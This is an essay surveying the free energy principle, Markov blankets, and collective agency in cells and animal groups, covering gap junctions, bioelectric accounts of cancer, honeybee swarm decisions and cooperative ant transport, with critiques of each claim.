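Friston uses Markov blankets to argue that anything with a lasting boundary will behave as though it were modelling its surroundings, an idea called the free energy principle. According to *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, the principle starts from the observation that living creatures keep returning to the same kinds of states. A fish stays in water, and a person's body stays at about 37°C. So for each kind of creature, some states are typical and others are improbable, or "surprising".

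Free energy combines this surprise with a measure of how wrong the system is about the outside world:

F = −ln p(s) + D

Here *s* is the state of the senses, and −ln p(s) is large when that state is improbable. We treat the internal state as encoding a guess about the outside, and *D* measures the gap between this guess and the correct probabilities given *s*. *D* is zero if the guess is right and positive otherwise.

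The bacterium's receptor responds half the time, so a response has a surprise of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Food is then present with probability 0.9. If the signal encodes a guess of 0.9, *D* is zero and *F* is 0.69. If it encodes a guess of 0.5, then

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

and *F* rises to 1.20. A system can reduce *F* by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting to reach less surprising states. "Active inference" is the theory that organisms do both.

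In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) gives what he calls a heuristic proof that this happens in a very broad class of systems. If parts affect one another only over short distances, distant parts are independent once we know the states of the parts between them. These intermediate parts form a Markov blanket. The states inside the blanket will appear to minimise free energy, a quantity that some statistical methods minimise to approximate correct probabilities. The inside will therefore appear to model the outside and act on it in ways that keep the system intact.

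The word "appear" is important because Friston's argument concerns how one can describe a system's behaviour. It doesn't show that anything in the system senses and corrects an error, which a goal in the cybernetic sense requires. A ball in a bowl also keeps returning to a typical state without sensing or correcting an error.

### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that blankets can nest, meaning that systems with their own blankets can assemble into a larger system that also has one. They apply this idea to living things from single cells to human beings, and others have extended it to societies.

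A ball of cells shows how this could work. Each cell's receptors and secretions form a blanket around its interior. If the cells in the middle interact only with their neighbours, the outward-facing receptors and secretions of the outer cells separate everything inside the ball from the water around it. The ball's blanket is therefore made of parts of its cells' blankets. Levin similarly describes the body as a shield that gives its stem cells more predictable surroundings.

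These boundaries do not have to follow anatomy. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* notes that a blanket need not match any single membrane. For instance, a model of a hunting spider might put the web inside the boundary because the spider detects its prey through the threads.

A group needs more than a Markov blanket to be a collective agent, because a mere aggregate, such as the commuters in the railway station, can have one too. If the world affects each commuter only through her senses, and she affects it only through her muscles, then the commuters' senses and muscles together separate their insides from the rest of the world. The commuters therefore have a joint blanket, and so do any three strangers on three different continents.

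### Objections to the free energy principle

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a more general criticism in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which would be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. An investigator can use a Pearl blanket to work out which variables she can ignore, but she needs assumptions beyond the mathematics to treat it as the edge of an organism. The bacterium illustrates this, since its blanket moved from the water to the surface of the cell when the modeller chose a different variable.

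Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in "On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy" (2022) that the principle is a method of modelling systems, and that using it this way does not confuse the model with reality. This is a fair defence of the method, but if the boundary depends on which variables the modeller chooses, the method can't by itself discover where an agent ends. Levin could accept this limit, because he asks only that a way of dividing up a system be useful.

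Vicente Raja and colleagues question the principle's breadth in "The Markov Blanket Trick" (2021). They argue that anyone who draws a blanket around a system can redescribe whatever happens inside it as inference, whether or not the system is an agent. They also argue that active inference assumes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Each affects the other only through the beam, so one can treat the beam as a Markov blanket and describe each clock as inferring what the other is doing. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this description and call it "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that can model the future consequences of their actions. The distinction is sensible, but it means that an agent differs from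 a clock in having foresight, not in having a blanket.

Other critics have found gaps in the mathematics. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, in "A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle" (2021), showed that different papers define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. They also gave counterexamples to a central step in the original argument. That step holds only under assumptions that earlier papers had not stated, and even then they found too little justification for interpreting the result as inference. They did not claim that the general idea was beyond repair.

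Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and discussed which kinds of influence between states the argument allows. In "How Particular is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?" (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then examined the principle in some of the simplest systems it might apply to. They found that its requirements held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and that systems in that range lacked the asymmetry between perception and action that living things usually have.

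These results cast serious doubt on the claim that everything with a boundary minimises free energy. They are a much weaker objection to using active inference to model particular organisms, because researchers can test such a model against behaviour without deriving it from a universal principle.

### When a group behaves like one agent

Peter Waade and colleagues take this more practical approach in "As One and Many" (2025). They start from the idea that a collection of active-inference agents can form a larger agent if it maintains a Markov blanket at the group level. The larger agent would then have its own model, and they ask how that model relates to the members' models.

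They simulated a collective with a Markov blanket and gave it a multi-armed bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward. They then estimated what model a single agent would need to have made the collective's choices. Even in this simple task, the group's model did not follow from its members' models in any straightforward way. If a real group were similar, studying its members one at a time could mislead us about how the group would behave.

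The researchers built the blanket into the simulation, so their result does not explain how a real group would form or maintain one. Fitting a single-agent model to a group's choices will also produce some estimate for almost any group, even strangers who have no contact with one another. A stronger test would fit two models to the same choices, one treating the group as a single agent and the other treating its members as separate agents who influence one another. The experimenter would then change the rewards and compare how well each model predicted the group's new choices. If the single-agent model did at least as well as the more complicated one, that would be a reason to treat the group as one agent, regardless of where anyone had drawn its boundary.

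## How cells are bound into a larger agent, and how the binding fails

Waade and colleagues built their group's boundary into the simulation, whereas the cells of an embryo have to become a group through their own activity. Levin proposes that gap junctions and the sharing of stress could bind them together. He treats cancer as a failure of this binding, in which a cell stops working for the body and pursues only its own survival. Evolutionary biologists start instead by asking why a cell would keep working for a body if it could leave more descendants by looking after itself.

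### Gap junctions

Most signals reach a cell from outside. A hormone, for instance, attaches to a receptor on the cell's surface, and the cell can respond, ignore it or stop making the receptor. An ion that arrives through a gap junction enters the cell directly, mixes with the cell's own ions and carries no mark of where it came from. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "wiping property" and links it to Levin's idea that coupled cells share a memory. If an injury to one of two coupled cells raises the calcium in both, they carry the same trace of the injury, with no record of which cell was injured.

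A simple electrical model shows how coupling removes private information. Suppose that two cells would settle at voltages *E₁* and *E₂* if left alone. Let *g* be how easily ions cross each cell's own membrane, and *G* how easily they pass through the gap junction. When the currents balance, the voltages differ by

V₁ − V₂ = (E₁ − E₂) × g / (g + 2G)

If *E₁* is −60 millivolts and *E₂* is −20, the cells differ by 40 millivolts when the junction is closed. They differ by about 13 when *G* equals *g*, and by less than 2 when *G* is ten times *g*. Both cells are then close to −40 millivolts, and it is impossible to tell from either cell's voltage which was originally more depolarised.

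The same coupling means that some kinds of exploitation also harm the exploiting cell. A cell that upsets its neighbour's ion balance also upsets its own, because the disturbance flows back through the junction between them. But this protection covers only what can pass through the junction, and only while the junction is open. A cell could still take more than its share of nutrients from the blood, or close its junctions before it disturbs its neighbours.

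Too much coupling is also a problem. If *G* were very large, every cell would have the same voltage, but a body needs its liver and skin to differ. Levin argues that too little sharing fails to bind cells together, while too much produces a "homogenous soup". He also thinks it is no coincidence that most anaesthetics, which remove cognition, close gap junctions. This is weak evidence for a link, because anaesthetics also act on many receptors and ion channels.

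### Sharing stress

Gap junctions spread information, but information alone doesn't make a cell help its neighbour. In Shreesha and Levin's simulation, correctly placed cells let a misplaced one through only if it shared its stress with them. Levin suggests that real cells share stress by leaking the molecules that mark it, and Shreesha and Levin point out that one stress-related protein, HSP90, does occur outside cells. In Levin's account, neighbouring cells cannot tell this stress from their own, so they become more mobile. Each cell acts only to relieve its own stress, so the tissue needs no separate mechanism for altruism.

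Shreesha and Levin evolved three populations of simulated embryos, which had to form a smiling face, over 1,000 generations and ten runs. In each generation, cells that could move rearranged themselves, the best tenth of the embryos survived, and random swaps in the survivors' starting layouts produced the next generation. On the 30-by-30 grid, embryos that shared stress formed a perfect face by about generation 400. Embryos whose cells could not move reached a score of 0.975 out of 1, and those whose cells could move but not share stress reached only 0.91.

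Cells that could move but not share stress did worse than cells that never moved. Early on, their movement made up for poor starting layouts, so selection did little to improve the layouts. Later, when the cells kept getting stuck, the layouts were not good enough to compensate. On a 50-by-50 grid, however, no population formed the face within 1,000 generations, and cells that shared stress had no clear advantage over cells that never moved.

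A more basic limitation is that the program required correctly placed cells to open a passage whenever a blocked cell shared its stress. The simulation therefore shows what happens if shared stress makes neighbours yield. Laboratory experiments are needed to test whether leaked stress molecules have that effect in a real embryo.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues left more to evolution. They gave a sheet of simulated cells the "French flag problem", a classic puzzle about how identical cells form a blue, a white and a red stripe. The level of one chemical determined each cell's colour. Every cell had the same small neural network, which controlled its gap junctions and its release of this chemical. The network could also release a second molecule, which the researchers called stress, that had no built-in effect on colour. They evolved populations of 350 tissues for 250 generations.

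In the tissue the researchers studied most closely, about 94 per cent of the cells ended up the right colour. With stress held at zero, the figure fell to 67 per cent and the cells in the red stripe died. The tissue could also repair some damage, although evolution had never selected for repair. When the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white, the tissue restored them within ten steps, but it could not recover when they turned the whole stripe white.

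The researchers had picked this tissue because its use of stress was so lifelike. Of ten successful tissues, it was the only one that depended on stress, and three of the others did better without stress. When the researchers changed the target pattern midway, the stress-dependent tissue scored 89 per cent and the other nine averaged 73 per cent. But one tissue is a poor basis for comparison, and its score was within one standard deviation of the others' average. The simulation also gave every cell a measure of how far its stripe was from the right size, which a real cell would have to work out from chemical signals.

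The simulated tissue sometimes began remodelling itself long after it had settled, so Pio-Lopez and colleagues watched real planarians for longer than usual. They used a drug to make 181 fragments regenerate without heads. Without further treatment, 22 per cent of these worms changed shape at least four weeks after the cut, and 61 per cent of those regained a normal single-headed body. The parallel is loose, because the simulated tissue drifted away from its target and came back, whereas the worms started without heads and most stayed that way until they died. A late recovery also does not show that stress caused it.

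### All-or-none decisions

Cells that are bound together should make the same choice when either outcome is possible. A frog's heart and gut lie asymmetrically because the two sides of the early embryo switch on different genes. Several treatments randomise this pattern, but Levin reports that each side still takes on a left or right identity as a whole. An embryo may therefore have two left sides or two right sides, but never a side that is a speckled mixture of both.

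Pigment cells behave similarly. Some treatments make a tadpole's pigment cells act like melanoma, an aggressive skin cancer. *Collective intelligence* reports that only some of the treated animals are affected, but that in each animal either every pigment cell converts or none does. If *n* cells each converted independently with probability *p*, the chance that they would all do the same thing would be

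pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For just 20 cells and a probability of one half, this is about one in half a million, so the cells are clearly not acting independently.

A tadpole's pigment cells might all convert, or all stay unconverted, without deciding as a group. Each cell could be responding separately to the same chemical in the blood, with the level above the threshold in some animals and below it in others. Street lamps come on together at dusk for a similar reason, because each has its own light sensor. An experimenter could test this by exposing only half of a tadpole's pigment cells to the signal. Both halves or neither should convert if the cells decide together, but only the exposed half should convert if they respond separately. *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* also describes a partial conversion, which is an exception to the all-or-none rule.

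### Cancer as a shrunken self

When a cell closes its gap junctions, it loses some of the signals that tied it to its organ. On Levin's account, it then behaves as its single-celled ancestors did, multiplying and moving to wherever conditions are good. He insists that a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, because both work for their own selves and the cancer cell's self has just shrunk from the whole body to a single cell. There are stages in between. The cells of a teratoma, a tumour that can contain teeth, hair and muscle, still cooperate to build tissues but not a body.

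Cancer cells tend to be depolarised. *The electrical tumor microenvironment* gives a membrane potential of −40 to −100 millivolts for mature healthy cells and 0 to −40 for most cancer cells. For human breast tissue, *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* cites −60 millivolts in healthy cells and −13 in cancer cells from patients. But stem cells and other dividing cells are in the same range as cancer cells, so depolarisation may have more to do with cell division than with cancer.

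To test whether voltage is a cause, researchers have changed it in tadpoles. Tufts Now's *Bioelectrical Signals Turn Stem Cells' Progeny Cancerous* (2010) describes how Douglas Blackiston, Levin and their colleagues depolarised a group of "instructor cells" by using ivermectin to open their chloride channels. Pigment cells some distance away then multiplied, grew long branches and invaded the gut, blood vessels and nervous tissue, much as a spreading melanoma would. The tadpoles were genetically normal. The proportion of tadpoles affected varied with the method used to disrupt the signal.

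*Ivermectin exposition during neurulation induces neural tube defects and neuromuscular alterations* disputes that ivermectin works through the chloride channel. If it did, it should have increased pigmentation at about 100 nanomolar or less, but it had no such effect at 100 nanomolar and a clear one at 500. The paper suggests that the drug acts instead on P2X4, a channel that opens in response to ATP. Since P2X4 lets positive ions into the cell, opening it would also cause depolarisation, so the objection casts more doubt on which channel is involved than on the role of voltage. The result also doesn't depend on ivermectin alone, since *Universal multilayer network embedding reveals a causal link* reports that pigment cells become invasive after exposure to muscimol, a drug that acts on receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA.

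This experiment fits the idea of a shrunken self less well than it first appears. The researchers depolarised the instructor cells, and the pigment cells changed because of a signal from those cells, so they were still responding to the rest of the body. And if all the pigment cells in an animal do convert by a joint decision, they are acting as a group just when each is supposed to be leaving it. Levin could reply that cells can decide together to behave separately. That is possible, but the conversion would then be a different process from the isolation of a single cell by closed gap junctions.

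The evidence better fits the more modest suggestion in *Resting Potential, Oncogene-induced Tumorigenesis, and Metastasis* (Lobikin, Chernet and colleagues, 2012) that cancer may result from a local failure of the cues that normally direct cells to serve the organism. A wrong cue can cause this failure as easily as a missing one.

In other experiments, Chernet and Levin (2013) gave frog embryos human oncogenes, which are genes that drive cancer. *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter* reports that the embryos developed tumour-like structures with depolarised cells, and that preventing the depolarisation could stop the structures from appearing. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, used a mutant form of KRAS, a gene involved in many human cancers. The structures had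 several features of real tumours, including rapid cell division, enlarged nuclei and a shortage of oxygen. Adding ion channels that hyperpolarised cells elsewhere in the tadpole made the structures significantly less common, even though the oncogene was still there. A later paper, *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, describes using light-activated channels to remove the structures after they had formed.

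According to *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, hyperpolarisation may cause tumour cells to take up more butyrate, a small fatty acid that slows cell division by blocking certain enzymes. If this is right, voltage controls how much of a growth-suppressing chemical enters the cells. We could then explain the result without supposing that the cells had rejoined a larger self, although we could still describe it that way.

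### The mutation-based account

The standard view is that cancer begins when mutations accumulate in genes that control cell division, death and repair. Mutant cells that divide faster leave more descendants, and natural selection within the body favours further mutations that help them spread. This explains why tobacco smoke and radiation, which damage DNA, cause cancer, and why some inherited mutations greatly increase the risk. It also explains why a drug that blocks a single mutant protein can effectively treat some leukaemias.

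Most cancer biologists also accept that a mutant cell's surroundings affect whether it forms a tumour. According to the bioelectric account, voltage is one of these influences, it can act over a distance, and changing it can sometimes suppress a tumour without repairing any DNA. This could be useful in medicine. The account is compatible with the mutation-based one, because a mutation can alter the proteins that control voltage, and a change in voltage can help a mutant cell multiply. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* treats depolarisation as a consequence of cancer-causing signals and, in some contexts, also a cause of malignant behaviour. When the tadpole results came out, a commentator in The Scientist's *An Electrical Switch for Cancer* suspected that such a process was responsible for only some tumours.

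Strasser (2025), in *Tumorigenesis as a trauma response*, tries to explain why cells disconnect. He argues that a tissue under stress it cannot relieve loosens the connections between its cells and tries out new forms. These connections include gap junctions, adhesion proteins, and the chemical gradients that cells use to detect their position. His best example is Barrett's oesophagus, in which years of acid reflux change the lining of the gullet into tissue that tolerates acid better. This change raises the risk of one form of cancer up to a hundredfold. However, the altered lining also accumulates mutations, so the example does not favour his account over the standard one.

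One prediction specific to the idea of a shrunken self is that reconnecting a cancer cell to its neighbors should do more than slow its growth. If isolation makes a cell cancerous, the reconnected cell should resume its part in building and repairing the organ, even with its mutations still in place. Levin cites older, encouraging findings that embryonic and regenerating tissues can make cancer cells develop normally. The decisive experiment would restore only the gap junctions, then damage the organ to see whether the former cancer cells help repair it.

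### Why cells stay together

Gap junctions can explain how cells act together, but a mutant cell that closed them and multiplied would leave more descendants within the body. Evolutionary biologists have identified three arrangements that limit the advantage of doing so:

- *A single-cell bottleneck.* Each new organism grows from one cell, usually a fertilised egg, so all its cells begin with the same genes.
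- *An early germline.* Many animals set aside the future egg and sperm cells early in development. A selfish mutation in a skin cell then cannot reach the next generation.
- *Policing.* Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that do not.

The bottleneck matters because of a principle called Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a sacrifice if

r × b > c

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number that others gain, and *r* is the genetic relatedness between them. In a body that grew from one cell, *r* is 1, and a cell's sacrifice pays if the others gain more than it loses. In an equal mixture of two unrelated clones, the average *r* is one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss.

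Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, distinguish organisms that form by "staying together", as animals do when an egg's descendants remain attached, from those that form by "coming together". Organisms whose cells have nuclei became multicellular between 10 and 25 separate times, depending on the criteria. Newman and colleagues also allow that a group of cells might become a new agent quite abruptly. Cells that stick together form a new kind of material, which can have properties that no single cell has. They rightly say that staying close is only a precondition for agency, since a clump of cells can have a shape without a goal.

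*Dictyostelium discoideum*, a social slime mould, lives as separate amoebae, unlike *Physarum*. When the amoebae starve, thousands gather by following pulses of a chemical they release. They form a slug that crawls towards light, then a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the cells die to make the stalk. In 2000 Joan Strassmann, Yong Zhu and David Queller mixed pairs of wild clones and found that in some mixtures one clone cheated, supplying more than its share of the spores. In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues let laboratory populations evolve for many generations while unrelated cells kept mixing. Cheats that could no longer form a stalk and spores on their own spread through the populations.

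The cells of a mixed slug therefore exchange signals and crawl to the light as one body, even though they don't fully share a fate and one clone exploits the other. This suggests that shared information is enough for a group to act as a unit for a while, but that this cooperation decays over generations unless the cells' interests also coincide. The amoebae receive each other's signals from outside the cell and have no gap junctions, so they don't test Levin's claim that direct coupling makes exploitation harder.

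Cells can also share a fate while sharing very little information. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported that yeast evolved to stay attached after dividing when the researchers repeatedly selected the cells that sank fastest. The cells in a cluster live or die together. But a cluster divides when physical strain breaks one of its branches, and the cells don't need to measure or correct its size for this to happen. Selection can act on such groups before they have any goals in the cybernetic sense.

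Chimeras, organisms made of genetically different cells, show that cells need not share a genome to develop into one body. Researchers can press two early mouse embryos together, and the cells often form one mouse of normal size with four parents. But these cells inherited their ways of cooperating from ancestors that grew from single eggs, so chimeric mice reveal little about how cooperation began. Some bryozoans, which are small colonial animals, are naturally chimeric, and Newman and colleagues report that the regions of such an animal may be only partly coupled. This would make sense if unrelated cells gain less from sharing everything.

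Planarians weaken the case that a single-cell bottleneck is necessary. Many reproduce by tearing themselves in two, so a new worm inherits a large population of stem cells. Planarians also do not set aside a germline early in development. Yet they are among the best animals at rebuilding a whole body. Their stem cells may compensate by policing one another, or these lineages may depend on cooperation that evolved when their ancestors reproduced through eggs.

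The evolved tissues of Pio-Lopez and colleagues could help separate the effects of shared information and shared fate. In the original simulation, the cells shared information through gap junctions. They also shared a fate, because each received energy according to how closely its stripe matched the flag, so a cell could starve because of distant cells' mistakes. One new version could reward each cell only for its own colour while leaving the junctions open, and another could keep the group reward but close the junctions. A third could put different neural networks in different cells and let them compete to reproduce. If tissues in the third version formed good flags at first but filled with cheats after many generations, the result would match what happened to the slime moulds, but in cells that have gap junctions.

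## When an animal group has a goal its members lack

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 drivers to follow one another around a 230-metre circular track at a steady 30 kilometres an hour. A jam soon formed and travelled backwards around the track, even though every car was driving forwards, because cars kept joining it at the back and leaving it at the front. The jam had a definite speed and persisted while the cars in it changed, but it had no goal.

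An ant colony also stays organized as its members come and go, and biologists readily say that it looks for food or chooses a home. But looking for food doesn't make the colony a collective agent, because single ants do that too.

### Watson's criterion

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), Richard Watson, a computer scientist at Southampton, asks whether a whole is more agential than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent in any absolute sense. He considers it more agential if the relations among the parts let them do better at what they already tend to do. The sign of this is delayed gratification, in which the parts give up a short-term gain and so reach a result they would have missed by always taking the nearest improvement.

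Random shaking can also free a system from a poor position, so Watson requires the detour to suit the particular obstacle. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the parts should have acquired their relations through experience. If a designer had arranged them, the designer might deserve credit for the success.

Suppose that every evening each member of two couples, Ann and Ben and Carla and Dan, chooses between two cafés. Each person gains 3 points for being with their partner and loses 3 otherwise. Each also gains 1 point for every member of the other couple in the same café and loses 1 for every member who isn't. If all four meet, everyone scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the couples are in different cafés, everyone scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Ann would do better if they all met, but if she switched cafés alone, her score would fall to −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. The same is true for the other three, so everyone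 stays where they are.

The four can also form habits over repeated evenings. Each evening they start in random cafés. Whoever has the most to gain moves first, and this repeats until nobody can gain by moving. Of the 16 possible starting arrangements, 14 end with all four together. In the other two, the couples start in different cafés and stay there. After each evening, the attachment between any two people grows slightly if they ended up together and shrinks by the same amount if they didn't. Partners always end up together. People from different couples do so in 14 cases out of 16, so on average their attachment grows (14 − 2)/16, or three quarters, as fast as the attachment between partners.

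When the attachment between partners has grown from 3 to 5, the attachment between the couples has grown from 1 to 2.5. If the couples are apart, Ben's pull on Ann is then 5, the same as the other couple's (2 × 2.5). After slightly more practice, the other couple's pull is stronger, and Ann crosses the road. By the original scoring, she drops from 1 to −1 and Ben drops from 1 to −5. Ben then follows her, and everyone scores 5. The group's total falls from 4 to 0 when Ann crosses, then rises to 20 when Ben follows.

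Watson's larger simulations work for the same reason. Good arrangements tend to be reachable from more starting points than poor ones, so the system visits them more often and its habits come to favour them. It can even find good arrangements that it has never visited.

But Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan all wanted company from the beginning. Watson measures success by the goals of the parts, so a group can meet his criterion without having any goal that its members lack. For each animal group, we therefore need to ask whose goal the group is pursuing and how well it does so.

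### Honeybee swarms choosing a home

When a honeybee colony divides, roughly 10,000 bees leave with a queen and hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a cavity to live in. A scout who finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, which directs other scouts to the site, and she dances longer for a better site. In 2001, Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered five swarms a choice of five nest boxes, one good and four mediocre. Four of the swarms chose the good one. If the swarms had chosen at random, the chance of at least four choosing it would have been less than 1 per cent.

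Most scouts visit only one site, so few could make this comparison themselves. Kirk Visscher and Scott Camazine found in 1999 that swarms could still decide when the experimenters prevented scouts from comparing sites. The choice depends on how many scouts gather at a site. Better sites attract scouts faster, and once about 20 to 30 are at one site together, they return and prompt the swarm to prepare for flight.

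Two equally good sites could leave a swarm deadlocked. In 2012, Seeley and colleagues gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Scouts from one box often butted dancers who were advertising the other, giving a short beep that made them more likely to stop dancing. Darren Pais and colleagues (2013) worked out how much of this "stop signalling" a swarm needs. Suppose that both sites have quality *v*, that scouts find and advertise them at a rate proportional to *v*, and that they lose interest at a rate proportional to 1/*v*. In suitable units, the deadlock breaks if the strength of stop signalling, σ, satisfies

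σ > 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

for *v* greater than 1. The threshold is about 3.6 when *v* is 2, but only 0.9 when *v* is 5. A swarm with σ = 2 would therefore choose quickly between two excellent sites but hold out if both were poor, which leaves time for a scout to find something better.

Only the swarm as a whole compares sites and reaches agreement, although each scout could be said to share its goal of finding a good home, since every bee benefits from one. A scout promotes the site she has seen, whereas the swarm tends to settle on the best site that any scout has found. The stop signals that help the swarm agree act on a division among the scouts, which is not a condition of any one bee.

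The swarm also delays gratification, since it spends hours or days exposed on a branch instead of moving into the first adequate hole. It would fail a strict version of Watson's learning condition, because bees inherit their signals. I think that version is too strict for deciding whose goal something is, because the origin of the signals doesn't affect which bee, if any, compares the sites.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

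Groups and their members usually face different tasks, which makes their abilities hard to compare. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) notes that animals are a partial exception because birds, for example, navigate both alone and in flocks. It also cautions that each member often already has the abilities the group needs.

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, had ants and people move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious moves fail, and the load fits through only after some awkward turns. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. Some human groups could not speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses,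 so they communicated mainly by pulling on the load, much as the ants did.

Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, summarises the results:

| Solver | Success |
|---|---|
| One ant | Rare |
| About 7 ants | About half, eventually |
| About 80 ants | All, eventually |
| One person | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
| People who could not talk | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
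| People who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

The large groups of ants improved because they kept moving in one direction for longer. In Dreyer and colleagues' model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is going. When many ants are following the motion, one newcomer can't easily turn the load. It slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, whereas a small group's load wanders. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term collective memory.

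*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025) tested this persistence with a robot that pulled on a load with the force of two or three ants. Groups of about three moved erratically before and after the pull. Groups of about 18 changed direction and were still going the new way five seconds after the robot stopped. Groups of about 54 mostly ignored it. A large group therefore holds its course well but responds poorly to an ant who knows the way. Persistence alone can trap a load in a dead end, but Ofer Feinerman, who leads the ant research, says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that individual ants then use their own knowledge of the route to free the group.

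The group's memory resembles the momentum that carries a ball over a small bump towards a lower valley, a case Watson places at the bottom of his scale. Momentum retains some information about the slope so far, but only as a single direction, and that information is lost when the ball turns. The ants' persistence is more useful because newcomers keep steering the group towards the nest. Even so, it is a better way to reach a goal each ant already has, since an ant with a crumb also heads home.

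The people shared a goal too, but working together helped them much less. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* suggests that those who couldn't talk gave up their own considered opinions for the consensus, so they tried the most obvious moves first. Groups that could talk did little better than a typical person alone. If 60 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, the chance that a random group of six contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.4⁶, or over 99 per cent. The groups were evidently poor at recognising and following that person.

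### Clearing a path for an unseen load

Feinerman's group has also found a case where the ants doing the work may know nothing about its purpose. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) report that while some longhorn crazy ants carry a large piece of food, others remove gravel from the route ahead. The researchers replaced the gravel with small beads and pinned the food in place so that it couldn't smear the beads. Ants cleared 259 beads in four experiments with one large piece of food, but only 12 in six experiments with a pile of crumbs.

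Clearing beads from the path is useful for moving large loads. A large load took a median of 13 seconds to pass through an empty corridor and 182 seconds when the ants first had to clear it of beads. Ants carrying crumbs took one second in the empty corridor and two seconds in the one with beads.

Fonio and colleagues found that ants pick up beads in response to fresh scent marks, which ants lay when recruiting others to food. They examined 155 encounters between ants and beads for these marks, and the person looking for the marks didn't know which beads the ants had gone on to remove. Ants that had never met the food cleared beads in response to the marks, and ants did so even when there was no large load. Crowding didn't seem to matter, because ants that removed a bead had met about as many other ants beforehand as those that left one.

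Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal exists only at the level of the group. They have good evidence that a clearing ant needs no idea of the load or its route, but it is less clear that the group has a goal in the cybernetic sense. Each ant could be following a simple rule, "remove small objects near fresh scent", which natural selection favoured because it speeds up transport. The group would then have a function that no ant understands, but nothing would be measuring how clear the path is. The fact that ants clear beads even when there is no load fits either reading, since a goal-directed system such as a thermostat also responds to misleading signals.

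An experiment could test this by blocking the cleared path and leaving the scent marks in place. If the ants began clearing another route to the nest, something in the group would be responding to whether the load can get home. If they kept removing beads beside the blocked path, the simple rule would be enough to explain their behaviour.

### Ants that circle until they die

Army ants are nearly blind and follow one another's scent. If a party loses the main column and its leaders cross their own trail, the ants can start walking in a circle, and each lap strengthens the scent that keeps them there. The naturalist William Beebe described a circle in Guyana about 1,200 feet around. Each ant took about two and a half hours to complete a lap. The circle lasted for two days, and many of the ants died.

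Walking in a circle doesn't rule out a goal, because people also do it when they get lost. But nothing in a group of circling army ants seems to detect the mistake. The ants follow scent and leave more of it as they walk, so the feedback reinforces the error. In a honeybee swarm, by contrast, stop signals help break a deadlock. The circle is still only weak evidence against treating an army ant colony as an agent, since the trapped ants have usually lost contact with the rest of the colony, and a severed part of an animal may also behave uselessly.

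### Whether a colony is an organism

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that an ant colony is literally an organism. Biologists have since tended to call such colonies "superorganisms". Like an animal's body, a colony is divided into members that reproduce and members that mostly don't.

Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno challenge the comparison in "Revising the Superorganism" (2019), arguing that a colony lacks the tight organisational closure of an animal. An animal's cells continuously maintain one another through a shared physiology, whereas a worker ant is already a complete organism with her own metabolism and behaviour. The colony holds together mainly through what its members do.

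The members of a colony depend on one another, though more loosely than the parts of an animal do. Queens need workers to feed them, and a colony can't replace its workers without a queen. Akiko Koto and colleagues (2015) found that carpenter ants kept alone lived for about six days, compared with about 66 for those kept in groups of ten. A colony may therefore meet the organisational account of agency to a lesser degree than an animal does.

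Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test that favours colonies. Something is a candidate for having goals if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. If it would survive only when fitted back into a particular position, any goal more likely belongs to the larger system. Beekeepers routinely move whole hives, so a honeybee colony passes. Most organs and tissues fail because they need to be connected to a blood supply. This reverses Levin's ranking, in which tissues are the best candidates for collective agents.

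Passing Bourrat and Barron's test makes a colony only a candidate. The test considers only the goals of survival and reproduction, so a salamander's limb could fail it and still correct its own length. Bourrat and Barron also warn that talk of goals can mislead researchers. Biologists once assumed that worker bees exist to serve their queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

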